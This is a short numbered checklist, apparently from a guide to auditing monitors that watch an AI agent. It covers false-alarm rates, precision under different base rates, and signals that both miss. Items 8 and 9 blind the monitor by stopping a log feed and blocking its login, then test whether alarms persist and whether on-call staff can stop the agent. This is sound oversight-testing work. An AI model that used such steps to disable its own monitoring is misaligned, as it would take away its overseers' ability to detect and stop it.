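5. Find out whether the false-alarm rate counts calls, sessions or items, and whether a person investigated the alarms.
6. Work out precision from the operator's own volume of sessions. Repeat the calculation with acquisitions ten times rarer and ten times more common than the operator's estimate.
7. Where the operator relies on two signals, count the planted items that both missed and the false alarms that both raised.
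8. With the operator's agreement, stop one log feed and block the monitor's login to one service. Record how long it takes anyone to notice.
9. Delete a planted key after its alarm and see whether the alarm stays set. Then ask the person on call to show that they have the authority to stop the agent at three in the morning.
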